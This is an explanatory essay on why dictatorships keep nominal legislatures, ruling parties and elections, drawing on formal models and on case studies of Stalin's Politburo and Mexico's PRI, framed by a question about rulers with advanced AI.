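# Why dictators keep legislatures, parties and elections, and whether a ruler with advanced AI would

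## The institutions and the puzzle they pose

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections. Most autocracies still have a legislature, a ruling party and elections of some kind. Political scientists long dismissed these institutions as decoration. Over roughly the past twenty-five years, many researchers have studied what rulers gain from them, and their answers range from buying off opponents to pleasing foreign donors.

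*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) defines a dictatorship as any state that is not a democracy. In a democracy, rivals contest power in free and fair elections and settle their conflicts through institutions. Dictatorships therefore include hereditary monarchies, military juntas, communist party-states and personal tyrannies.

### Familiar names, different functions

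A legislature debates and votes on laws. In a democracy it can reject the government's proposals, and in many countries it can dismiss the government. Autocratic legislatures seldom do either. Menteşoğlu Tardivo, in *Political institutions in authoritarian regimes may look democratic*, reports that 95% of bills pass in authoritarian regimes and 76% in democracies. These figures understate how much more often democratic legislatures resist the government, because a democratic government that expects to lose a vote will often withdraw the bill first. In *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?*, Jensen's (2012) collection of short essays by ten scholars, the political scientist Thomas Pepinsky translates an Indonesian saying about a deputy's job under Soeharto, who ruled until 1998, as "show up, sit down, shut up, get paid."

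A ruling party is the party through which an autocrat governs. A governing party in a democracy knows it may lose the next election, but an autocrat's party can use the state's money, jobs and police to prevent that. Other parties may exist alongside it. In *Political Institutions under Dictatorship*, Gandhi (2008) surveyed every dictatorship from 1946 to 2002, counting each year in each country as one case, and found that several parties were legal in 58% of cases. Anyone outside the regime's own party could take seats in a legislature in only half of those cases.

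Elections vary most of all. Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009), in *Elections Under Authoritarianism*, use "authoritarian elections" for any election in a nondemocratic regime, from single-candidate plebiscites to fairly free contests. The regime's survival is usually not at stake, because the incumbents monopolize state resources and force. Candidates for parliament often compete to become the go-between who brings state jobs and favours to a district, and voters choose among them on that basis, knowing that the assembly will decide little.

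Legislatures, parties and elections of this sort are nominal institutions. They have the names and forms of their democratic counterparts but give nobody a reliable legal way to replace the ruler.

### How common they are

Sudduth reports in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* that between 1946 and 2010, ruling parties existed in about 73% of autocracy-years (one country in one year of autocratic rule) and legislatures in about 78%. In Gandhi's data, the share of dictatorships with a legislature varied by year from 60% to 88%, and the share that banned parties altogether varied from 8% to 25%.

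V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries on democracy, counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population. Measurement error could put the number anywhere from 84 to 105. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes 57 of the 92 as electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections for the executive without the freedoms that would make those elections fair. The other 35 are closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Closed autocracies can still have legislatures, as China, Vietnam and Cuba do.

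Nearly every country now has a legislature. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world body of national parliaments, counts 188. But rulers can still govern without one. The IPU's British group (BGIPU) reported that the number of parliaments fell from 193 to 190 after those of Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sudan stopped functioning. Afghanistan's stopped because the Taliban had taken the country in August 2021.

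### Why this is puzzling

Nominal institutions cost money. Deputies expect salaries and favours, and elections need campaigns and officials. These institutions also bring together people who might otherwise have trouble meeting, and give them a platform.

After taking the presidency in 1964, Brazil's generals kept Congress open but rewrote the party rules so that in practice only two parties could exist. One general explained that the government party was to support the government and always win, while the opposition party was to oppose it and always lose. In 1968 a deputy, Marcio Moreira Alves, made a speech suggesting that Brazilian women avoid relationships with soldiers until democracy returned. The military demanded that Congress lift his immunity from prosecution. Congress refused in a vote that December, and the next day the regime began removing and jailing legislators. Congress hardly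 met for several years, but elections continued, and in 1974 the opposition party made large gains. Scott Desposato, who tells the story in Jensen's collection, dates the start of Brazil's gradual return to democracy from that election.

Some rulers lose office more directly, by losing an election. Nord and colleagues classed Hungary, then under Viktor Orbán, as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. By August 2026 ConstitutionNet, a website on constitutional reform, was referring to his challenger, Péter Magyar, as prime minister. A ruler deciding whether to hold an election has to consider this risk, even though one could argue that a ruler who loses office this way was never quite an autocrat, since the border between autocracy and democracy is blurred.

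Gandhi reasons that every dictator would have nominal institutions if they improved a ruler's reputation and had no drawbacks, and that no dictator would have them if they could undermine the ruler. In fact, dictators have made different choices. Idi Amin in Uganda and Augusto Pinochet in Chile banned legislatures and parties on seizing power, Mahathir Mohamad in Malaysia governed with several parties in parliament, and King Hussein of Jordan closed and reopened his parliament four times.

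### Two threats

The benefits rulers get from these institutions must relate to the two dangers they face. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), distinguishes the threat from the population, which has no share in power, from the threat from the ruler's allies. These allies are the people inside the regime whose support the ruler needs to stay in office, such as generals, ministers and party chiefs. No ruler commands enough soldiers, money and administrators alone, and the people who supply them can also withhold them.

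Popular uprisings are the threat to dictators that makes the news. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square, and protests spread across the country. He was under arrest within three days, and soldiers shot him after a summary trial.

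Regime insiders removed most of the authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Svolik counted 316 such leaders, excluding those who left through natural death, elections, votes by a ruling body or hereditary succession. The manner of exit was clear for 303. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%, as Leonid Brezhnev and others removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

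The two threats are connected, though, which a count by category hides. Ceauşescu fell to a crowd, but only after the army refused to keep shooting. Rulers who rely on soldiers to repress the population also give those soldiers the means to turn against them.

Svolik also examined all changes of leader in dictatorships over the same years, including the peaceful ones. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, who cite his work, about two-thirds of these changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. A constitution is therefore a poor guide to who will hold power next in an autocracy. Any explanation of nominal institutions must account for why people who could ignore the rules would follow them.

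### Promises nobody can enforce

A builder will usually finish a roof before receiving the last payment because a court would make the customer pay. Without the court, the customer has no reason to pay once the roof is finished. The builder foresees this and never starts, which leaves both worse off than if the customer could have bound himself to pay. This is a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because its maker will gain by breaking it later and nobody can enforce it.

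Autocrats often make promises that no one can force them to keep. Suppose a ruler facing a revolt promises a general a larger budget in return for putting it down. Once the revolt is over, the ruler needs the general less, and no judge can compel a dictator to pay. A general who expects this may hold back or join the rebels, though the rebels could also break their promises once they hold power. Gehlbach and colleagues find the same problem well beyond the army. Investors fear that the regime will confiscate what they build, and poor citizens who win concessions during an uprising fear losing them after it ends.

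Dividing the spoils is therefore not enough to solve the ruler's problem. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a deal really shares power only if the ruler also gives up enough power that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler.

### What people will not tell a ruler

The other difficulty is a lack of information. Suppose a manager who fired the last two people to complain asks a staff meeting whether everyone is happy with the new schedule. Everyone nods, but the manager learns nothing from it, and employees who hate the schedule still don't know whether others do too.

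The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which in politics means hiding one's real opinion of the regime out of fear. Kuran used it to explain why revolutions can surprise everybody, including rulers such as Ceauşescu, who himself called the rally that turned against him. People differ in how many others must protest before they will join. A few will protest alone, others will join once they see those few, and more will then join them. A country can therefore look calm for years even though one small demonstration would be enough to start an uprising.

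Fear also keeps bad news about policy from reaching the dictator. Svolik's example, in Jensen's collection, is Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962, a forced drive to collectivise farms and make steel in backyards. Nobody dared to oppose it, and famine and repression killed more than 30 million people.

Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, called the problem the "dictator's dilemma". Repression silences opponents, but it also hides discontent from the ruler, who may end up less secure. The dilemma may be less severe than it sounds. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, point out that under heavy repression the opposition cannot tell how popular the ruler is either. Opponents who do not know how many they are may hesitate to act, which gives the ruler some protection even without knowing the size of the opposition.

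### The reasons on offer

Scholars have proposed five main reasons for keeping nominal institutions, and each answers one or more of these difficulties.

Co-optation means giving possible opponents posts, money or policy concessions so that they gain from the regime's survival. Gandhi argues that policy concessions in particular need a forum, and that an assembly lets a ruler hear demands and meet some of them without looking weak.

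Power-sharing, in which the ruler regularly gives allies a share of the benefits or decisions of government, is meant to solve the commitment problem. Councils and parties with fixed rules and regular meetings help allies notice when the ruler is cheating, but *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that this works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

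The third reason is that these institutions give the ruler information. Votes show where the regime is unpopular and which local officials are incompetent, and deputies can report complaints that citizens would never take to the ruler themselves.

Elections may also signal strength. A ruler who does something a weak ruler would find hard, such as turning out an enormous vote, may convince wavering allies and opponents that a challenge would fail.

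The last reason is that foreign governments and lenders may reward a country that has a parliament and holds elections. Good Authority's *What good is a fake legislature*, an essay by three political scientists, notes that calling oneself a democracy can bring financial credit from aid donors.

These reasons can all be true in different places, or in one place at different times. Gandhi and Lust-Okar warn against inferring an institution's purpose from its effects. Many regimes inherited their parliaments from colonial powers at independence, and a ruler may find a use for an institution that someone else set up for another purpose.

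### The window-dressing view

According to the older view, dictators keep nominal institutions only for the last of the five reasons. On this view the institutions are window dressing. Dictators point to them as proof of their democratic credentials, but the institutions have no effect on how they govern. Gandhi quotes a report by the American aid agency USAID on the communist states of Eastern Europe and Central Asia: "Elections were a sham. Parliaments had no real power."

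There are good reasons to think that legislatures under dictators have little real power. Pepinsky writes that in Malaysia and in Indonesia under Soeharto, most policy came from ministries and informal consultation with the executive, and that specialists on the two countries rarely studied the legislatures' influence on it. In his view, the Indonesian assembly kept up a "useful fiction" of democracy.

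Gandhi found that dictatorships with legislatures and parties allowed more freedom of speech, spent less on their armies and had faster economic growth than those without, which is evidence against the view that these institutions are mere decoration. But rulers choose their institutions, and the circumstances that lead a ruler to open a parliament may also produce the growth, a problem known as endogeneity. Barbara Geddes, also in Jensen's collection, suspects that the growth comes from a bargain with business rather than from the legislature. In her account, rulers who hold elections need campaign money, get much of it from business people, and protect those people's property in return.

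Gandhi's other objection was that if legislatures were mere decoration, with no downside for the ruler, every dictatorship would have one. That objection has weakened because nearly all dictatorships now have legislatures, but the power of those legislatures still varies. In *Lawmaking under authoritarianism*, Bonvecchi and Simison (2026) ask why some are more powerful than others, a question the window-dressing view cannot answer.

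Most of the proposed reasons assume that a ruler needs other people to fight, administer and report what the public thinks. Advanced AI might do much of that work. If it let a ruler govern with far fewer human allies, which reasons for keeping a legislature, a party and elections would remain?

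## The Soviet Politburo: sharing power with allies who can rebel

Power-sharing depends more directly than the other four reasons on how much a ruler needs other people. The Soviet Politburo is a good case to study because Stalin needed his colleagues there in the 1920s but could have them shot by the late 1930s. After he died in 1953, his successors needed one another again.

The Politburo was a committee of about a dozen senior communists. Formally, it answered to the Central Committee, a larger body that party congresses elected. Rees (2004) writes in *The Nature of Stalin's Dictatorship* that the Politburo could overturn any law and overrule any institution, and that 2,000 to 3,000 decisions went out secretly in its name each year. The country also had a parliament, with one candidate for each seat, but the party leadership made the important decisions.

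### How the committee stopped meeting

Boix and Svolik describe the Politburo between 1919 and the purges of 1936–38 as a "collective leadership". Members discussed the key decisions there and mostly followed formal rules on membership, agendas and decision-making. Because they met regularly, they could notice if the leader tried to bypass them. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, counts 80 formal meetings in 1922, of which Stalin attended 79.

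Party rules favoured whoever had the majority. In 1927 the opposition inside the party, led by Leon Trotsky, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, wanted party members to receive its rival programme before the next congress. They claimed that people in Lenin's Politburo had been free to express other views. Gregory recounts in *Lenin's Brain* that the majority refused, citing rules on timetables and the danger that a second programme would create a second party.

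Formal meetings became rarer well before the purges. Wheatcroft counts 57 in 1931, 24 in 1933 and 9 in 1936, then 4 in 1938 and 2 in 1940. The historian J. Arch Getty gives a much higher figure for 1930, seven or eight a month, perhaps because he includes working sessions. But he finds the same decline, with the Politburo never meeting more than once a month by 1936.

By then the meetings also involved little discussion. In the early and mid-1930s an average of 53 to 72 people attended, only seven or eight of whom were full members. Each item came with a draft resolution, which the Politburo could accept, reject, postpone or send to a smaller group for redrafting. Most decisions never reached a meeting. In 1922 the Politburo settled 1,295 items at meetings and 299 by polling its members separately. In 1936 it settled 88 at meetings and 3,279 by poll.

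Getty's chapter, *Stalin as Prime Minister* (2005), argues that the Politburo was never a collective decision-making body and was always a façade for the dealings of powerful individuals and groups. This description fits the mid-1930s well, but "never" seems too strong for 1922, when about nine people met every four or five days and settled most of the business at those meetings.

On 14 April 1937, on Stalin's initiative, the Politburo handed urgent decisions to two five-member commissions, one for foreign policy and one for the economy. Stalin, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich sat on both. Stalin no longer needed the consent of the other Politburo members, even formally, and Rees concludes that the Politburo effectively ceased to exist as a collective body that year.

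The purges also killed many people who had sat on the Politburo. Stalin had four members from Lenin's time executed (Zinoviev, Kamenev, Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov) and sent an assassin to kill a fifth, Trotsky, in Mexico. Several of Stalin's protégés died too, including Nikolai Yezhov, who had run the secret police at the height of the terror.

Boix and Svolik point out that the Politburo's formal rules hardly changed during any of this. Stalin governed with a group of four to eight others, whom he chose himself. He decided when and where they met and what they discussed, and they often met late at night and without minutes. The Politburo had become a hollow institution, one that keeps its name and formal rules but no longer constrains or informs the ruler.

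Stalin held fewer formal meetings but did not necessarily consult fewer people. The visitors' log from his Kremlin office, which Wheatcroft used, records 343 hours of meetings in 1936 and 828 in 1937. Molotov was present for 87% of the 1937 hours. On this evidence Wheatcroft considers Stalin "quite collegial" for most of his rule. But Stalin chose whom to invite, so he could learn a good deal from his visitors without sharing any power with them. A colleague who objected could be left out of the next meeting or killed, and he had no committee meeting at which he was entitled to speak.

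### What the ruler and the allies can do to each other

Boix and Svolik model why a ruler would accept a committee like the Politburo and later abandon it. They set the total political power in a country to 1. The ruler's own power, λ (lambda), is the share the ruler controls without allies. Notables, people with local influence such as provincial party bosses, hold the rest. The power threshold, κ (kappa), is the share a group needs to govern. A ruler with less than κ must recruit allies who hold the difference, μ = κ − λ.

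Suppose κ is 0.6 and λ is 0.2. The ruler needs allies with 0.4, which leaves notables outside the government with another 0.4. A challenger who wins over all of these outsiders is still 0.2 short of the threshold and has to take that 0.2 from the ruler's allies. Since the allies hold 0.4, half of them must defect. More generally, the outsiders hold 1 − κ, so the challenger needs a further 2κ − 1 from the allies, and the share of allies who must defect is

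ρ* = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ).

As the ruler gets stronger, the numerator stays at 0.2 and the denominator shrinks, so ρ* rises. A rebellion succeeds only if more than ρ* of the allies defect. At λ = 0.3, that is more than two-thirds of them. At λ = 0.4, ρ* reaches 1 and no rebellion can succeed. The allies therefore lose the power to replace the ruler at λ = 0.4, although the ruler needs them until λ = 0.6.

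A ruler between 0.4 and 0.6 cannot form a government alone, but nobody else can form one without this ruler. The allies could presumably halt the state if they all stopped working, but they could not put anyone else in charge, and the ruler can replace a few troublemakers with notables from outside. Boix and Svolik limit their formal analysis to rulers weaker than 1 − κ, which is 0.4 here, so the model does not cover this range.

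Below 0.4, there are enough potential rebels to act, but they may not rebel. Each ally hears a slightly inaccurate version of a challenger's offer and does not know what the others have heard. In the model, an ally rebels only if the offer seems worth more than ρ*(r + b), where b is what the ally receives from the ruler and r is the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails. The offer has to be better when the ruler gives the ally more, when the punishment is harsher, or when the plot needs more people.

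### How much patience the bargain needs

The ruler promises the allies a share of the benefits of government, such as revenue and jobs. In a good year, which happens with probability π, the benefits are worth 1 and the allies together should get μβ, where β sets how generous the deal is. In a crisis there is nothing to share.

Only the ruler sees the accounts, so when the ruler announces there is no money this year, the allies cannot tell whether this is true. To deter lying, they must be ready to rebel whenever they go unpaid, which means they sometimes overthrow a ruler who was telling the truth.

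By cheating in a good year, the ruler saves μβ and risks losing office. Cheating does not pay if

μβ ≤ φδV.

Here φ (phi) is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, V is the value of staying in office from next year on, and δ (delta) is the ruler's patience. A δ of 0.7 means the ruler values a benefit next year at 70% of the same benefit today.

A council can help by showing the allies the accounts. They then need to rebel only when the ruler really has cheated, so an honest ruler no longer risks losing office in every crisis. That makes V larger, and the ruler has more to lose by cheating. Working this through gives the least patience that a ruler needs in order to keep the bargain:

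- with institutions, δ = μβ / [μβ + πφ(1 − μβ)]
- without institutions, δ = μβ / [μβ + φ(π − μβ)]

The first is always lower as long as crises can happen. The table continues the example with κ = 0.6 and assumes that 70% of years are good, that allies receive benefits in proportion to their power (β = 1), and that a rebellion's chance of success is 1 − ρ*. The last assumption is one simple setting of the model, so only the pattern in the last two columns matters.

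| Ruler's own power λ | Allies needed μ | Share who must defect ρ* | Patience needed with institutions | Patience needed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

At λ = 0.3, a ruler whose patience is 0.68 keeps the bargain if there is a council and breaks it otherwise. At λ = 0.35, the same ruler breaks it even with a council.

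Boix and Svolik state in their main text that a stronger ruler is harder to hold to a bargain, because a rebellion is less likely to succeed. In a footnote they concede that the overall effect of λ is ambiguous, because a stronger ruler also has fewer allies to pay and so gains less by cheating them. In the table, for example, the ruler with 0.3 needs slightly less patience than the ruler with 0.2. The result for very strong rulers is firmer. If a rebellion cannot succeed, seeing the accounts does not help the allies, because they can do nothing about what they find.

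Boix and Svolik write that by the time of the purges Stalin had enough power to rule alone, but their argument doesn't depend on his having been that strong. Rees notes that Stalin intimidated his subordinates but could not dispense with them. That sounds more like the range between 0.4 and 0.6, where the ruler depends on allies who cannot replace him.

### The war and Stalin's absences

The Politburo's decline is consistent with the model, but also with many other explanations. To show that Stalin's excessive power was the cause, Boix and Svolik looked for times when something outside the committee shifted power back toward his colleagues, and found two.

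During the Second World War, Stalin could not personally run the front, the factories and the railways, so his deputies gained some independence in their own fields. In *Stalin's War Cabinet*, Khlevniuk (2018) compared the leaders' formal status, how far Stalin delegated to them, how their joint bodies worked and how safe they were from him, and found a relative "normalisation" of the dictatorship in those years.

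After the war, Stalin took much of this independence back. Boix and Svolik rely on an archival history by Khlevniuk and Yoram Gorlizki. According to *Cold Peace*, a review of that history in Reviews in History, Stalin attacked his deputies to restore the harsh relationships of the late 1930s, but did not intend to wipe them out. Georgy Malenkov, for instance, was severely reprimanded in 1946 over faulty wartime aircraft.

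The war is better evidence about the deputies than about the Politburo, which held no formal meetings from 1941 to 1944. A new State Defence Committee under Stalin ran the war. In December 1945 Stalin himself proposed that the Politburo meet every Tuesday, but by Wheatcroft's count it had six formal meetings in 1946 and only two more before Stalin died.

The other shift came when Stalin grew old and ill. He spent 143 days on holiday in 1950 and 154 in 1951. He received visitors in his Kremlin office on 47 days in 1951, compared with 250 in 1939. The rest of the inner group kept meeting without him, as a bureau of the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. They met 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. Unlike Stalin's night-time gatherings, this bureau had a fixed membership, agendas and procedures, and each member had areas of responsibility. From February 1951 Malenkov, Lavrenty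 Beria and Nikolai Bulganin took turns chairing it.

Gorlizki and Khlevniuk consider the bureau to have been a "genuinely collective agency" when Stalin was away. Its members debated questions fully and set up commissions to establish the facts. This is the best Soviet evidence for the model, because the same people, under the same constitution, began to follow rules once the man who could ignore them was away.

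This was still some way from sharing power with Stalin. The bureau dealt mostly with the economy, and Stalin kept foreign policy, defence, the security police and appointments largely to himself. Beria and Malenkov apparently knew the labour camps and agriculture needed reform, but could do nothing while he opposed it. In October 1952 Stalin replaced the Politburo with a Presidium of 25 people, read out the names himself, and then kept Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan off the smaller bureau that was to do the real work. Nikita Khrushchev, another member of the inner group, believed Stalin was preparing to get rid of the old leaders altogether.

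### The committee comes back

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. The next day the surviving leaders cut the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, to ten full members, nearly all of them from the old inner circle. In their history of the Politburo, Löwenhardt, Ozinga and van Ree call this a revolt of the old Politburo against its dead leader. The party restored the name Politburo after Khrushchev's fall in 1964, according to a Wilson Center bulletin.

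Regular meetings resumed at once, and so did meetings of the Central Committee. Rees observes that the new leaders quickly changed policy in the areas where Stalin had blocked debate. They curbed the security police, moved investment toward farming and consumer goods, and tried to improve relations with the West. None of them could dominate the others as Stalin had, and Malenkov had to choose between leading the party and leading the government.

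They also used the committee against one another. They purged Beria in 1953. In 1957 several leading members suspected that Khrushchev, by then party leader, was making decisions without them as a first step toward removing them, and they tried to unseat him. The Central Committee sided with him and the attempt failed. His colleagues removed him in 1964. Boix and Svolik interpret the 1957 episode as an example of their model. In their account, the members met under rules that everyone knew, so they could see the leader breaking those rules while they still had time to act.

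### Myerson's argument: allies who can compare notes

In the Boix–Svolik model, a council lets allies see how much there is to share. In 2008, the economist Roger Myerson proposed that a council could also let allies see how the ruler treats each of them. An ally who learns that the ruler has cheated a colleague can join that colleague in abandoning the ruler. Gehlbach and colleagues present a simple version of this argument with a ruler and two notables.

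The ruler faces a challenge in each of two periods. Each time, the notables decide separately whether to help, and a notable who helps loses 3. If both help, the ruler survives for certain. If only one helps, the ruler survives with probability s, and if neither helps, the ruler falls. A ruler who survives both periods receives 5, and each notable receives 4. Between the periods the ruler can pay wages, but nothing forces this.

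Helping twice costs an ally 6 and brings in 4, so each ally needs a wage of at least 2. A ruler who pays both has 1 left over.

In the second period, a notable who helps alone can expect 4s − 3, which is a loss if s is below 0.75. A notable who helps alongside the other gets 4 − 3 = 1. Each will therefore help only if the other does too.

Now suppose each notable learns at a council whether the ruler paid the other. They can agree to both stop helping if either goes unpaid. The ruler would then lose everything by cheating one of them, and so pays both and keeps the 1.

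Without a council, each notable knows only about their own wage. If the ruler cheats one, that notable stops helping, but the other doesn't find out and keeps helping. The ruler saves 2 and can expect 5s − 2. At s = 0.7 that is 1.5, more than the 1 from paying honestly, so the ruler would cheat. The notables can work this out in advance, so they refuse to help in the first period and the ruler falls. A ruler in this position is better off with a council that makes cheating impossible to hide.

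The council makes this difference only if s is between 0.60 and 0.75. A weaker ruler does not need it. At s = 0.5, the ruler would get 0.5 from cheating one notable and 1 from paying both. Such a ruler depends so heavily on both notables that they can trust the promise without seeing each other's wages.

A council cannot make a stronger ruler's promise of wages more believable, because the notables will defend this ruler in the second period whether or not they were paid. At s = 0.8, even a notable who helps alone can expect 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2, which is more than the zero from not helping. The notables therefore could not credibly threaten to walk out, even if both knew that the ruler had cheated them.

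The stronger ruler is still not always safe. With these numbers, the notables would realise in the first period that no wage was coming, so they would have no reason to help then. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rulers in this range may have further commitment problems, and that institutions may have a larger role in solving them.

The two models differ on weak rulers. In Myerson's, a weak ruler's promises are good enough without a council, while in Boix and Svolik's, a council makes the bargain easier to keep for any ruler whom allies can still overthrow. Myerson's notables make their threat work by coordinating, but Boix and Svolik think that when people are risking their lives, the distribution of power matters more than a shared understanding about when to act. The failed attempt to remove Khrushchev in 1957 slightly supports Boix and Svolik's view, since his opponents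 on the Presidium coordinated but still lost because the Central Committee backed him.

### What the Politburo cannot prove

The main difficulty is that nobody can measure λ. Boix and Svolik infer from the purges and from Stalin's treatment of the Politburo that he had too much power, but his treatment of the Politburo is what they are trying to explain. They also date the end of collective leadership to 1936–38, although the number of formal Politburo meetings had already fallen by more than four-fifths between 1931 and 1936. One could reply that Stalin's power had been growing throughout those years, and Rees does date his dictatorial power from 1933 or even 1930. But without a separate measure of λ, almost any timetable would fit the theory.

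The two shifts were meant to get around this problem but only partly do. Stalin's illness reduced both his control and the amount of work he could do, and a tired ruler who still held all the power might have delegated the economy to a committee anyway. The terror changed the balance of power, but it also raised r, the punishment for a failed rebellion, and that alone would have made the allies less likely to rebel.

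Another possible reason nobody overthrew Stalin is that his colleagues did not trust one another. Gehlbach and colleagues summarise a model by Daron Acemoglu and others in which any group can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do, but the winners cannot promise to stop there. If three Politburo members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, Beria has 10 and Stalin has 20, the other four have 22 between them, enough to remove Stalin. But the three weaker men would then have 12 against Beria's 10 and could remove him next. Beria foresees this and refuses to join, so Stalin is safe. Once Stalin is dead, the three do remove Beria. They stop there because if two of them eliminated the third, the stronger of the pair could then eliminate the weaker.

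The numbers are invented, but the order of events is right. In this model, Stalin survives without ever being stronger than all his colleagues combined. An episode in Khrushchev's memoirs might support the model. After the German invasion of June 1941, when Stalin's authority was at a low point, members of the Politburo went to see him and asked him to take charge again.

Boix and Svolik also claim that sharing power through institutions keeps rulers in office longer, and they test this on data from many countries. The Soviet case alone suggests the opposite. Stalin ruled for about fifteen years after the purges and died in office, while Khrushchev governed with a working committee that removed him after eleven years. Boix and Svolik's model predicts frequent changes of leader where power-sharing has collapsed, unless the allies have become too weak to rebel.

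## Mexico, 1929–2000: rotation in office and very large election victories

Unlike the Soviet leaders, Mexico's ruling party eventually agreed on how a leader should leave office. The rule was that each president served one six-year term and then handed over to another member of the party. The party held elections on schedule and let other parties compete in them, and it stayed in power from 1929 to 2000.

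### A party for the winners of a civil war

Porfirio Díaz had ruled Mexico for more than thirty years when a revolution began against him in 1910. "No re-election" was one of the revolutionaries' slogans, and their constitution of 1917 barred presidents from serving again. Revolts continued through the 1920s. Álvaro Obregón, a revolutionary general who had already been president once, had the constitution changed so that he could return, and won the election of 1928. A Catholic militant assassinated him before he took office. The killer's grievance was the government's treatment of the Church, but ambitious politicians could still see the danger of trying to return to the presidency.

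Plutarco Elías Calles, the outgoing president, proposed a single organisation for the revolutionary leaders, the local bosses and the many regional parties. It began in 1929 as the National Revolutionary Party and took its final name, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), in 1946. In *Voting for Autocracy*, the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni describes it as an agreement among politicians to divide the benefits of office and prevent any one of them from taking everything.

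The rule against re-election took some years to work as intended. Calles did not run again, but he dominated the next three presidents from behind the scenes. Lázaro Cárdenas, president from 1934 to 1940, exiled him in 1936, and after that, presidents gave up most of their power when they left office. Cárdenas also turned the party into a mass organisation by grouping workers and peasants into national confederations tied to it, and he won their loyalty with land reform and social legislation.

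### Why an ambitious politician would wait

Calles needed the PRI's founders to give up their private armies. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) uses a small game to show why such a deal is hard to make. The game begins when a potential rival decides whether to acquire the means to rebel, which the allies in the Boix–Svolik model already have.

Suppose the presidency is worth 10 a year to whoever holds it. If each year's benefits count for 90% as much as the previous year's, holding the office indefinitely is worth 100. A rival can spend 5 on building a conspiracy and another 10 on a rebellion that has a 40% chance of success. Rebelling is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to him.

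If the rival stays loyal and doesn't conspire, the dictator has no reason to fear him, and so no reason to keep a promise to pay him. The rival foresees this and conspires. Paying him after that doesn't give him a reason not to rebel, because he keeps the money either way.

A party can offer the rival a career instead. Suppose it starts next year with a post worth 3 a year, and promotions raise that value by 2% a year. If he were certain of getting it, the career would be worth about 33 to him today. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that the party will reward him, it is worth 26, slightly more than rebelling, so he stays loyal. At 70% it is worth 23, so he rebels.

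The deal therefore depends on how far the politician trusts the promise. Magaloni argues that the dictator must let the party control appointments, so that a politician's career no longer depends on the dictator's gratitude. The dictator can still purge people who become too powerful, but if he does this often, the others stop expecting to be promoted and begin to plot against him.

The six-year term made the promise easier to believe, because even the most senior politicians could hope for the presidency. *Voting for Autocracy* notes that the party banned re-election for all elective offices, so lower posts also fell vacant regularly. The term limit also gave politicians less reason to fight for the presidency. In the example, holding the presidency for six years is worth 47, compared with 100 for holding it indefinitely, and rebelling is worth only about 4.

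That calculation assumes a successful rebel would also have to leave after six years. Magaloni thinks Obregón's murder helped here, because it gave politicians a common understanding of when to resist. They might disagree about whether a president was abusing his power, but anyone could recognise an attempt at re-election.

The system also relied on some deception. Only one person could become president every six years, and the outgoing president in effect chose him. Few of the most powerful contenders had a reasonable chance, but Magaloni acknowledges in a footnote that the ruler had to persuade each of them that he did.

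### Why let other parties compete?

The Soviet Communist Party also gave out careers, but it allowed no rivals on the ballot. The PRI had been holding multiparty elections for decades before donors began to ask for them, so the usual explanation, that the elections made the regime look democratic, fits Mexico poorly. Magaloni accepts that explanation for some poor African countries in the 1990s, whose governments needed foreign aid.

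In her account, multiparty elections mainly strengthened the president's own allies. A faction that felt cheated could leave, form a party and run a candidate against the PRI. This was much easier than a coup, so the threat was more credible, and the president had to treat the factions better to keep them. He could not easily cancel the elections, because all the factions would lose the option of leaving to compete and so have a common reason to resist.

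Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2024) doubt that autocrats need elections to share power. In *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*, they argue that rulers and allies can bargain more safely in private, and that elections publicise facts about the regime that insiders would prefer to keep quiet. This is a fair objection to the idea that elections are a place to bargain, but it has less force against Magaloni's argument that insiders gain from elections because they can take a quarrel to the public.

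### Winning by more than necessary

Politicians were free to leave the PRI, and their defections could have destroyed it. To keep ambitious politicians inside, the party had to convince them that they would lose if they ran against it. Magaloni thinks this is why the PRI wanted enormous victories even when a modest one would have kept it in office. Even in races with no serious opponent, its campaigners painted towns across the country in the party's colours, which were also those of the national flag, filled its rallies and got voters to the polls.

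A loyal career is also worth much less if the party might not last. In the example above, a 5% chance each year that the party loses power for good would reduce the value of waiting from 26 to 16. More politicians would then leave, which would make defeat more likely.

The PRI could win large majorities even if voters did not like it. It used election results to find out which places supported it, then gave them public money and withheld it from the others. Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2003), in *Tragic Brilliance*, model this as a threat to punish towns that elected the opposition, and report that data on Mexican municipalities support the model. Voters who expected the PRI to win nationally might vote for it so that their town kept its funding for roads or irrigation.

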